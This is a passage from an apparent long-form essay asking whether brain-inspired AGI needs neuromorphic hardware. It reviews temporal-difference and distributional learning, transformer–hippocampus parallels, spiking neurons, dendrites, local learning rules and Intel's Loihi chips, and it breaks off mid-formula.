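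The algorithm also leaves much of how animals learn unexplained. A single number can't distinguish one kind of reward from another, so Schultz and colleagues warned that a learner relying on it might approach food when thirsty. Dopamine neurons also mostly didn't respond to signs that something unpleasant was coming. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, considers it unlikely that the brain mainly uses a globally broadcast error signal to determine which synapses to change.

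Engineers use the method anyway. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 study of how the brain might compute the error, calls the method a cornerstone of most real-world successes of reinforcement learning.

### A range of forecasts instead of an average

In the second case, neuroscience borrowed from AI. An ordinary critic learns only the average reward. If a coin toss gives a reward of either 0 or 10, the critic's prediction settles around 5, a reward the toss never gives. Distributional reinforcement learning instead trains many critics with different degrees of optimism, so that together they describe the range of possible rewards.

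One way to do this is to give each critic two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. For the coin toss, a critic's forecast V stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A critic that responds three times as strongly to better-than-expected outcomes as to worse-than-expected ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, while one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If the toss then unexpectedly pays 5, the first critic registers a negative prediction error, the second a positive one, and an unbiased critic none.

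In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this disagreement in mice. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they analysed recordings from a Harvard laboratory. In one task, a mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. If all dopamine neurons shared one forecast, they should all switch from firing less than usual to firing more at about the same amount of liquid.

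Some neurons switched from firing below their usual rate to firing above it between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. When the mouse got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. To check whether this was noise, the researchers split the trials into two random halves. A neuron's switching point in one half predicted its switching point in the other. They also found both kinds of response within a single mouse, so differences in optimism between mice couldn't fully explain the result.

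A second task used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% smell significantly more optimistically than average and 9 significantly more pessimistically. Chance alone would have produced about 3 such neurons in total. The theory also predicts that neurons reacting more strongly to good news than to bad have higher switching points, as in the coin-toss formula, and the researchers found a strong correlation in that direction.

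Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) report in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the team could reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards in the task from the neurons' firing rates alone. In 2024, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extended the finding to single neurons in a frontal area of the primate cortex, but notes that the theory doesn't explain all the variety among neurons there.

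The program again leaves out the biology. A mouse probably stores its forecasts in a separate set of neurons that inhibit the dopamine cells, while the program stores them as a list of numbers, each with two learning rates. Engineers already knew that distributional methods worked, because they had done well on a standard set of Atari video games. They can improve the performance of some deep-learning systems by a factor of two or more. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson take the mouse result as a sign that AI research is on the right track, since the brain already uses the same algorithm. The result is more useful as evidence that people solving an engineering problem on ordinary computers can reinvent something the brain does.

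### Transformers and the hippocampus

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) reports that transformers were developed without the brain in mind, yet with a few changes they closely resemble an existing model of the hippocampus and the cortex next to it. This part of the brain is involved in memory and navigation.

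A transformer's main operation is attention, which lets each item in a sequence gather information from the others. Each item produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The program compares one item's query q with every key k, and then mixes the values v according to how well the keys match:

y = Σ softmax(q · k) v

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the best match. For instance, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. In a sentence with a missing word, the query might best match the keys of nouns and verbs, so those words would contribute most to the guess.

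The neuroscientists' model is the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which Whittington and Behrens had helped to create. One part keeps track of where an animal is by updating a list of numbers every time the animal moves. The other part is a memory that binds each location to what the animal saw there. The model stores a set of memories p in a matrix of connection strengths, M = Σ pᵀp. To recall something, it multiplies a query by the matrix:

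qM = Σ (q · p) p

The model compares the query with each stored memory and adds up the memories in proportion to how well they match, which is attention without the softmax. To get this form, Whittington and colleagues considered only one step of recall, which can take several, and dropped the step's nonlinear part. They also assumed that the model learns to give its memories equal prominence.

In the test, a simulated animal has to predict what it will see next. It sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. It should expect the cat again. It has never gone west from the pig, so it can't remember the answer. It has to know that these four moves bring it back to where it started, which is true in any flat space.

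Whittington and colleagues made three changes to the transformer so that it could play the game. Its queries and keys contained only positions, and its values contained only what the animal had seen. Each step could attend only to earlier steps. The model also learned to calculate positions from the animal's movements, whereas a standard transformer encodes each item's place in the sequence with fixed sines and cosines.

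After training on many layouts, some of the learned position codes resembled grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Other units resembled place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The modified transformer also learned much faster than the original brain model, although the researchers hadn't optimised that model's code for speed and said they couldn't call the comparison fair.

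The result illustrates Marr's levels well because the same operation has two plausible physical forms. A GPU performs attention by multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2020, Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield suggested how brain tissue might do it with two pools of neurons, one representing the query and the other the memories, with the keys and values stored in the connections between them. The memory pool behaved like place cells in the simulation.

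The resemblance has limits, however. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) shows that attention is mathematically identical to recall in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, if the keys and values are both the stored patterns. But a real transformer usually learns separate keys and values, adds many other components, and passes its data through a fixed stack of different layers instead of repeating one operation until the result settles.

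Neurological evidence also complicates the comparison between a language model and the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech. They suggest that the cortex might do something similar to the hippocampus, using short-term memories of its own. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likens the way attention retrieves related information to the way the hippocampus connects people, places and events, but makes no claim about anatomy.

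### Monty, a deliberate copy of the cortex

The transformer's likeness to the brain was an accident, but the Thousand Brains Project, which Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta started, is copying the cortex on purpose. Hawkins thinks the cortex consists of thousands of similar units called columns, and that each one learns models of whole objects. In his theory, a column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. A cup's handle, for example, keeps the same coordinates when the cup moves.

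The project's program, Monty, copies these two data structures. Viviane Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins described the design in a 2024 paper. Each of Monty's learning modules acts as a column. It receives features such as the curve or colour of a surface from a small moving patch of a sensor, along with the patch's location and orientation. As the sensor moves, the module compares these features with its stored models and gradually rules out objects that don't fit. Several modules can also vote, which lets them agree on an object after fewer movements.

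Monty leaves out the neurons. In Hawkins's theory, columns track locations with something like grid cells, but Monty stores an object as a set of points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates. It is written in Python and runs on conventional computers.

In 2025, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on simulated household objects, asking it to identify each object and its orientation. They reported that it generalised well, learned new objects quickly without forgetting old ones, and needed little computation compared with deep-learning systems. Most neural networks lack these abilities, which brains have, so Monty is the clearest example here of a useful result from copying a theory of the cortex. But the team tested its own system on a narrow task that suited it, and recognising objects falls far short of general intelligence. Monty's success also doesn't establish that real cortical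 columns work as Hawkins thinks.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its disputed label

The brain-inspired part of a program may not be what makes it work. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, is an example. It has two connected modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. Its designers compared this arrangement to how brain areas work at different speeds.

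The model attracted attention because it had only 27 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Its designers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model that August. It scored 32% on a private set of puzzles, which was still impressive for its size. The foundation then ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points. Repeatedly feeding the model's answer back in for revision, a less prominent feature, mattered much more. The foundation also found that much of the score depended on training the model on example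 grids from the same puzzles it would later have to solve.

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced the two modules with one small network that repeatedly improved its answer, and dropped the biological justification. Her Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More*, had about 7 million parameters and scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, better than the model it simplified.

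The hierarchy, the part with the most explicit link to the brain, therefore contributed little. The repeated revision could be called brain-like too, since the brain is full of feedback loops. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, lists the lack of such feedback among the ways in which most current AI differs from the brain. But the label would mean little if it covered every useful loop, because mathematicians were improving rough answers by repeated correction long before anyone knew about cortical feedback.

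Temporal-difference learning better deserves to be called a brain algorithm than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does, because it predicts what particular neurons do, including a dip in firing when nothing visible has happened. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is only loosely analogous to brain areas, and removing most of the features described by the analogy reduced its performance only slightly.

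### What language models show about hardware

Large language models are the most capable example of AI on conventional chips. Fellous and colleagues write that these models show human or superhuman performance on a variety of language tasks but are fragile on many others. The researchers attribute part of the models' heavy power use to running on digital computers instead of hardware that computes more like the brain.

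In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Qin, Cohen and Reddy linked these models to the hippocampal work. They gave 11 publicly available models short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about something the statements only implied, such as who Carol's grandmother was. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on familiar names.

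The researchers then altered the models' internal activity. They took the numbers that a model had produced for "Eve" while reading about a different family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy, and put them in place of the numbers for "Beth". If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact about Eve, it should have gone on naming Daisy as her mother. Instead it answered as though Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. The model had evidently stored the shape of the family separately from the names. To a good approximation, it simply added the two together:

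activity ≈ (pattern for the name) + (pattern for the role)

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine also stores the layout of a space separately from the things in it, so it can reuse what it knows in a new place. The language models acquired this separation by learning to predict text, without anyone building it in. The resemblance is only partial, though. Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored relationships as links between pairs of people and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everyone on a single map.

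Language models run on conventional chips, so nothing they can do requires neuromorphic hardware. They can do much of what people once thought only a brain could do, and they organise knowledge in at least one way that neuroscientists had proposed for animals. Anyone who thinks AGI needs special hardware has to name an ability that language models lack and explain why conventional chips can't provide it.

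This evidence is somewhat biased, however. Developers had GPUs, so they chose algorithms that GPUs run well. Fellous and colleagues note that GPUs are excellent at dense calculations, in which nearly every number takes part, and inefficient at sparse ones, in which most numbers are zero. Brains rely heavily on sparse activity, so an important brain algorithm might be missing from today's AI because it runs slowly on GPUs. The other examples have a similar bias, because they are all algorithms that people understood well enough to program. A brain algorithm that depended on the details of its neurons would be unlikely to appear among them.

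Language models also leave open whether AGI needs more of the brain's algorithms. Byrnes doesn't think these models are a path to AGI as he defines it, but many people at the companies that build them do. Fellous and colleagues lean towards thinking that something is missing. They point out that a language model normally stops changing its connections after a long period of training, whereas people keep learning and consolidate their memories during sleep. They also hypothesise that a generally intelligent machine would need a real or simulated body that can act on its surroundings, and suggest that language models may so far be showing only "simulated general intelligence".

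People can disagree completely about language models and still share Byrnes's expectation that AGI will run on conventional chips. The companies expect to build the first AGI on those chips with little help from neuroscience. Byrnes thinks developers still have to discover some important algorithms, but he expects the same chips to run them. The workshop's proposals for lifelong learning don't obviously require a new kind of chip either, since a programmer can write software that keeps updating its memory.

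## Whether spikes, dendrites and local learning rules can be left out

The algorithms that already run on ordinary chips are ones people could write down without mentioning neurons. A harder test is to ask what a machine would lose without the features of real neurons that some researchers consider part of the brain's algorithm. The main candidates are the timing of spikes, the computing that may go on inside dendrites, and learning rules that let each synapse change using only the signals that reach it.

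### Spikes and their timing

Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, gives typical figures for when a neuron fires. The voltage across its membrane is about −70 millivolts at rest, and the neuron fires when input from other cells lifts it to about −50. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model of this. It describes the voltage V between spikes with one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

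Here I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage, V, leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to V_rest.

Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds and a steady current makes RI equal to 30 millivolts. A program can advance the voltage one millisecond at a time by adding a tenth of the right-hand side. V then rises from −70 to −67, −64.3 and −61.9, and passes −50 on the eleventh step. The neuron spikes and resets to −70, so it fires about 90 times a second. If RI is 25, it fires about 60 times a second, and if RI is 15, the voltage levels off at −55, so the neuron never fires.

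In a rate code, all the information is in how often a neuron fires. Each unit in an ordinary artificial network outputs a continuous number, which can represent a firing rate. So if the brain used only rate codes, a programmer could leave out the spikes and lose very little.

In a timing code, when the spikes occur also matters. Suppose each incoming spike raises the same model neuron's voltage by 4 millivolts, and this increase then leaks away. Six spikes arriving together raise the voltage from −70 to −46 millivolts, so the neuron fires. Six spikes arriving 10 milliseconds apart never raise it above about −63.7 millivolts, so the neuron doesn't fire and the spikes have no effect on the neurons further along.

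Maass argues that rate codes are too slow for some of what the cortex does. People can recognise a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds, even though the signal passes through at least ten synapses from the retina to the temporal lobe. In monkeys, a single visual area can finish its processing in 20 to 30 milliseconds. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so just estimating the firing rate of one of them would take at least that long.

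This is a strong argument against reading the rate of one neuron at a time, but a cell could add up spikes from many neurons. A hundred neurons that each fire 50 times a second together produce about five spikes per millisecond. Still, Maass also cites a long list of experiments suggesting that many nervous systems use the timing of single spikes, so a copy of the brain's algorithms may well have to preserve timing in some form.

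A program can preserve the timing of spikes without simulating the spikes. If a neuron conveys something by firing at 12.4 milliseconds, the program can store the number 12.4. Anyone arguing that spikes themselves matter would have to show that neurons can do things with spike times that are difficult to do with ordinary numbers.

### What Maass proved about spiking units

Maass proved a result of roughly this kind. In his clearest example, a network receives n numbers and must output 1 if any two are equal and 0 if they all differ by at least 1. Either output is acceptable in all other cases.

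A single spiking neuron can detect whether any two of n numbers are equal if each number arrives as the time of one spike. Equal numbers produce simultaneous spikes, which together push the neuron's voltage over its threshold, while spikes that arrive far enough apart don't. Maass proved that a network of sigmoidal units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a smooth S-shaped curve, needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units (those between the network's input and output) for the same task.

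In the cortex, two simultaneous spikes are rarely enough to make a neuron fire. Maass therefore analysed a more realistic version, in which the neuron responds only when two groups of three neighbouring synapses all receive spikes at once. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, a common estimate, he found that a sigmoidal network would need at least 1,663 hidden units to match it. By contrast, a small spiking network can compute anything that a small sigmoidal network can.

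A second paper by Maass, *Noisy spiking neurons with temporal coding have more computational power than sigmoidal neurons* (1997), showed that networks of spiking neurons still have strictly more computational power than sigmoidal networks with the same number of units when the spiking neurons are noisy. This matters because real neurons are noisy, and noise could have removed an advantage that depends on exact timing.

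People who work on spiking networks sometimes rely on results like these. Peter Stratton, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, said in a 2024 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 184 Peter Stratton*) that theorists had rigorously shown spiking networks to be more powerful than ordinary artificial networks. He added that many people find spiking networks finicky and think they don't work in practice.

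Maass's claim that spiking networks are "more powerful" is about how many units they need. He did not prove that they learn faster or need less data, and he did not find a task that sigmoidal networks can't do at all. With enough units, sigmoidal networks can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired.

His theorem also compares spiking networks only with other neural networks, while a programmer can use any procedure. To find two equal numbers among 10,000, a program can sort them and compare each with the next. This takes roughly 130,000 comparisons, which a laptop does almost instantly. So Maass gives good reason to think that one biological neuron can do the work of many artificial units on some tasks, but not that an AGI would need spikes.

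### Dendrites

The integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point where all the input adds up. Real cortical neurons receive thousands of inputs spread over a tree of dendrites, and several synapses active at once on the same branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. One important cause is the NMDA receptor, a molecule at many synapses that lets in more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited.

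Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much complexity this adds. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron with an elaborate dendritic tree, from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the model cell and had to predict, to the millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire.

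In a first check of the method, a network with a single hidden unit imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was far harder to imitate. In the 2020 version, only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good fit, accounting for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

The journal version, also titled *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the model cell. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the extra depth was needed to reproduce one known mechanism in the dendrites.

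In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, St Jules (2021) initially concluded that people might be underestimating the computing power of brains by a factor of up to 1,000. If so, running a brain-like algorithm could take much more computing power than one would estimate from the number of neurons alone.

In the replies, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that each imitation network would have about 100,000 parameters and need about as many arithmetic operations per millisecond of activity, or 10⁸ per second. The brain's 10¹¹ neurons would then require 10¹⁹ operations per second, though Kokotajlo wrote 10¹⁷, apparently by mistake. The corrected figure is 1,000 times the 10¹⁶ that he recalled as the middle estimate in a well-known forecast of how much computing AGI would need.

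Neither number is a good estimate of what an AGI would need, because imitating a neuron exactly is different from doing its job. Kokotajlo compared a neuron to a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where the leaf will land takes an enormous calculation, but that doesn't make the leaf a powerful computer. For most purposes, it's enough to predict that it will land somewhere near the point directly below it.

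Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher, identified two missing tests. Nobody had run the experiment in reverse to see how many realistic neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Two systems can each be very bad at imitating the other simply because they work differently, and he thought this could easily account for a factor of ten. The researchers had also imitated only one neuron at a time. A large circuit might need far fewer artificial units per neuron, if many quirks of the individual cells don't affect what the circuit does.

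Byrnes also thought much of the complexity was probably not useful. He pointed out that even a first approximation of a transistor's physics takes three equations with 22 parameters, though its job in a digital chip is to be on or off. His favourite paper on dendrites treats them as doing simple logic on their inputs, such as firing only if two signals arrive together, or if either one does, which a programmer can write in a line of code.

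He made this argument mainly for the cortex and thalamus, since a microscopic worm has so few neurons that every oddity in them might be useful. He also noted, against his own argument, that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a model of a neuron and not a real one. Real neurons appear to do things the model leaves out, such as storing information by changing how active their genes are.

St Jules still thought the result made it slightly more likely that dendrites do a lot of useful computing. If one artificial unit had been enough to imitate the cell, that would have nearly ruled the idea out. Kokotajlo agreed but called this weak evidence, because almost everything in biology is hard to simulate. St Jules eventually settled on a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000, but admitted this was mostly intuition.

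Even a factor of 1,000 would only mean that more computation is needed. Beniaguev and colleagues reproduced nearly all of their model cell's behaviour with an ordinary deep network, which ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. If dendrites turn out to matter, programmers can add layers that perform the same computation without simulating the chemistry.

### Local learning rules

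The brain seems to differ most from present AI in how it learns. Training a network by gradient descent requires calculating how much each connection contributed to the error, which backpropagation does by working backwards from the output.

For example, suppose a hidden unit connects to two output units with strengths 0.8 and −0.5, and the errors at the outputs are 1 and 2. Ignoring the shape of the unit's response curve, backpropagation assigns the hidden unit an error of

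0.8 × 1 + (−0.5) × 2 = −0.2

The program then uses this number to adjust the connections coming into the hidden unit.

A neuron would have trouble doing the same calculation. The strengths 0.8 and −0.5 belong to synapses on other cells, and synapses generally carry signals in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections running backwards with exactly the same strengths, and would have to keep the two sets matched as it learned. In a 2025 survey of alternatives to backpropagation, Etter says there is no biological evidence for such precise symmetry. Backpropagation also gives each layer an error that depends on the output of the whole network. In addition, AI developers normally train a network before using it, while animals learn as they go.

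The brain therefore probably relies more on local rules, under which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins and perhaps a broadcast signal such as dopamine. The best-known example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if its input repeatedly arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the input arrives just after. If this rule is central to human learning, spike timing would matter for learning even if the brain computed mostly with firing rates.

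Etter gives several reasons to doubt that the rule explains most learning. It works over milliseconds, while the events an animal has to connect are often seconds apart. The evidence for it also comes mostly from many repetitions in slices of brain tissue, whose chemistry differs from a living brain's. In the hippocampus, a different process can give a neuron a new place field, the location that makes it fire, after a single visit, and this process probably depends on long-lasting voltages in the cell instead of exact spike times. A copy of the brain's algorithms might need to learn from one experience in this way, but a program could presumably do so by keeping a record of the last few seconds.

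Stratton makes a broader case for local learning. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee about a million, yet bees tell each other where to find pollen. He considers gradient descent inefficient and thinks fast local rules would suit robots, which collect training data far more slowly than language model developers collect text. But much of what insects do is innate, so their behaviour is ambiguous evidence about learning rules.

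Stratton also conceded that gradient descent had gone further than he expected. He was testing his own spiking network, which learned by local rules, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that conventional networks had long been able to classify accurately. He said it did better than any earlier spiking network of its type, but other researchers had told him that spiking networks that worked on MNIST failed on bigger problems. He thought networks like his would never quite equal gradient descent on such tests, because they aren't given the exact output they should have produced.

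Researchers have had better results by loosening backpropagation's requirements. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random connections. In the example above, random strengths of 0.3 and −0.9 would give the hidden unit an error of 0.3 × 1 + (−0.9) × 2 = −1.5. This has the right sign but the wrong size, and other random strengths might have got the sign wrong too. The method still works surprisingly well, because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

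Sign symmetry keeps only the signs of the forward connections, which gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1. Etter reports that sign symmetry in some cases approaches backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Target propagation sends each layer a desired pattern of activity instead of an error, and the better versions also come close to backpropagation on image classification. Burstprop uses single spikes and rapid bursts to signal errors, and on MNIST it performs about as well as a form of backpropagation with the same network.

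For years, predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, worked poorly in deep networks. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reported in *μPC* that they had used it to train networks of more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks. This removed one obstacle, but these tasks are much simpler than training a large language model.

These successes support the idea that brains learn by something like backpropagation, which Burstprop can approximate. But the closer a biological rule comes to backpropagation, the less a machine loses by using backpropagation itself. A local rule would matter more if it gave a machine an ability that backpropagation doesn't, such as learning new tasks for years without forgetting old ones. Accuracy on MNIST or ImageNet is little evidence of such an ability.

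Artificial networks also leave out Dale's principle, the regularity that most neurons either excite other cells or inhibit them. A unit in an artificial network can do both, but this seems to make little difference. Etter cites work in which networks that followed the principle trained as efficiently as ordinary ones, as long as the inhibition kept the excitatory signals in a suitable range.

### Spiking networks on conventional chips

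Spikes might make an AI more capable. Researchers can test this without a spiking chip, because any computer can simulate a spiking network. Running that network on a spiking chip might be cheaper.

In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026) used a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. They took a standard actor-critic program and replaced the actor with a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, leaving the two critics unchanged. The actor's last layer did not spike either, because the robot needed smoothly varying commands, which are awkward to produce from a train of spikes.

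The researchers also departed from biology by training the robot's controller with backpropagation. A spike is all or nothing, so its output has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The researchers therefore used a surrogate gradient, which means the neurons still spiked but the program calculated its corrections as though their output changed smoothly.

They tried four network sizes and trained each version from ten random starting points. A run succeeded if the robot scored at least 300 points:

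| Units per hidden layer | Successful runs, spiking | Successful runs, conventional | Training time, spiking | Training time, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 70% | 80% | 54 min | 24 min |
| 200 | 60% | 80% | 80 min | 23 min |
| 128 | 70% | 60% | 66 min | 26 min |
| 64 | 10% | 10% | 44 min | 10 min |

Hunter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reward between the two versions at any size. This doesn't establish that the versions perform equally well, because the study tested only one task and, with ten runs, a single run makes the difference between 70% and 80%. But there is no sign that spikes helped. The spiking version also took almost three times as long to train on average, probably in large part because a conventional computer has to step each neuron through time.

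SpikingBrain is a much larger example, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Yuqi Pan and colleagues, a group centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences, released them in 2025. They modified an existing conventional model and continued training it on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. SpikingBrain shows that a language model can represent its internal activity as spikes without a neuromorphic chip. It can process very long texts quickly, mainly because it uses a form of attention that needs less computation, which other developers use without spikes.

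Luke Darlow and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo introduced the Continuous Thought Machine in 2025. It uses the timing of its units' activity but represents that activity with continuous numbers instead of spikes. Each unit has its own small network that processes the recent history of its inputs. The program measures how closely the activity of different units rises and falls together, and uses these measurements to select which parts of the input to attend to and to produce its answer. The team trained the program by backpropagation.

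Darlow and colleagues tested the Continuous Thought Machine on mazes, image recognition and other tasks, aiming to explore the idea rather than set records. The model makes it harder to argue that anyone who wants neural timing must also accept spikes, though it doesn't establish that an AGI needs neural timing.

### Whether the brain's algorithms suit spikes

Byrnes suggests that neurons may be poorly suited to running the brain's algorithms, whereas people who defend spikes usually assume the two fit well. He argues in the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that a fast processor doing one step at a time can imitate a slower one that does many steps at once, but not the other way round. Engineers can build either kind, while evolution could build only the slow, parallel kind.

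By Maass's figures for vision, a signal passes through about ten synapses in 100 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. A processor running at a billion cycles per second gets through 100 million cycles in the same time. If some part of human thought would be easier with a long chain of quick steps, the brain has had to do it another way, and studying brains wouldn't reveal the easier method.

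Maass also found calculations that some spiking units handle badly. In the simplest units, an input's effect switches on and off abruptly. No network of these units, however large, can check whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ for arbitrary fractions, although three ordinary threshold units can. Spiking units whose response rises and falls gradually, as in real neurons, don't have this limitation, but they fire at slightly different times depending on their inputs. A network of them that passes yes-or-no answers from layer to layer therefore needs extra neurons to resynchronize the spikes.

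The reader who argued with Byrnes in favour of neuromorphic hardware also conceded that he had trouble seeing how spiking neurons could run certain brain algorithms, including one from a leading mathematical theory of how the cortex makes predictions.

But these difficulties arise with algorithms that people devised. The brain's algorithms and neurons evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, so animals whose algorithms suited their neurons should have had an advantage. Some calculations, such as finding equal numbers, suit spikes very well, but nobody seems to know how well the brain's algorithms suit its neurons overall.

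### A test for an indispensable detail

Blocking NMDA receptors in a rat couldn't settle whether they belong to the algorithm, for the same reason that removing glia couldn't. A better experiment would compare two artificial systems that differ only in the detail under test, with the same data, the same amount of computing and equally careful tuning. The task should be something people still do better than machines, such as learning a new skill from a few examples without losing old skills. Researchers would then make both systems larger. If the system with the detail kept improving while the other levelled off, and no substitute for the detail closed the gap, that would be strong evidence that the detail was part of the algorithm.

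Matching the total computation is especially important when testing dendrites. A network whose units have elaborate dendrites will probably beat one with the same number of simple units, because each unit does more computation. A more informative test would compare it with a network that has enough extra simple units to make the total computation equal. Hunter and colleagues' comparison has roughly the right form, since they swapped one component and kept the rest the same, but settling the question would take many more tasks and much larger networks.

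Even then, someone could later find a substitute that the researchers hadn't tried, so any finding that a feature is indispensable would be provisional. The researchers would also most likely run both systems on conventional chips. If the system with spikes or dendrites clearly did better, that would mean Byrnes's definition leaves out too much, but it would also show that a conventional chip can simulate the missing detail. The case for neuromorphic hardware would then depend on whether that simulation was too slow or too expensive.

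## What neuromorphic chips do and what their makers use them for

Neuromorphic chips are faster or use less energy than conventional chips mainly when running networks whose units are inactive most of the time. Such networks suit devices that have to process video or sound all day on a small battery, so Byrnes's impression that most researchers in the field work on low-power sensors is plausible. But some researchers use the same chips to simulate whole brains or to calculate how heat spreads through a machine.

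### One signal through a digital chip

Intel's Loihi 2, one of the most advanced neuromorphic chips, has about 120 small processors called neurocores. Each neurocore simulates a group of neurons and stores their current state and the strengths of their incoming connections in its own memory.

An ordinary camera records the whole scene many times a second, whether or not anything moves. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness it measures changes. If a cup rolls off a table in front of an event camera, pixels along the outline of the falling cup send a stream of signals, while pixels facing the wall behind it send almost nothing.

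On the chip, each event becomes a spike. In a digital chip, a spike is a short packet of data with an address that determines where it goes, so the chip doesn't need a real voltage pulse like a neuron's. Circuits between the cores carry the packet to the right core. That core looks up the connections on which the spike arrives and adds each connection's strength to the input of the neuron it leads to.

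The next step depends on the neuron model. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the wiring of a fruit fly's brain with a variant of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Besides the voltage v, the chip stores an input g for each neuron. Both are zero at rest, and otherwise they change as follows:

dg/dt = −g/τ_g

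dv/dt = (g − v)/τ_m

The input fades quickly (τ_g is 5 milliseconds) and the voltage follows it more slowly (τ_m is 20 milliseconds). The neuron fires when the voltage v exceeds 7 millivolts.

If a single spike raises g to 11 millivolts, v climbs to about 1.8 millivolts and then falls, so the neuron doesn't fire. If four such spikes arrive together, g starts at 44 millivolts, and v passes the 7-millivolt threshold on the seventh one-millisecond step. The core then resets both numbers to zero, looks up where the neuron's output goes and sends new packets. When a neuron doesn't fire, the core sends no packets for it, so the cores that would have received them have nothing to look up.

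Loihi's circuits also work without a central clock. According to *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020), the cores of the first-generation chip synchronize at the end of each time step before starting the next. A step can therefore finish quickly when few neurons fire, but the cores still have to update their neurons' voltages at every step, even when none fire.

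### Why the chips need sparse activity

If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, a conventional chip running them as an ordinary network does a million multiplications at every step, including those for units whose output is zero. An event-driven chip handles only the connections from active units, so if 2% of the units are active, it handles 20,000 connections.

Each of those 20,000 costs more, however. A GPU reads connection strengths in long, regular blocks and can reuse each one for many inputs, while an event-driven chip has to route packets and look up scattered entries. Let f be the fraction of units that are active, e_s the energy needed to deliver a spike over one connection, and e_m the energy of one multiplication in a regular block. For N connections, the two chips use roughly

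event-driven: f × N × e_s

conventional: N × e_m

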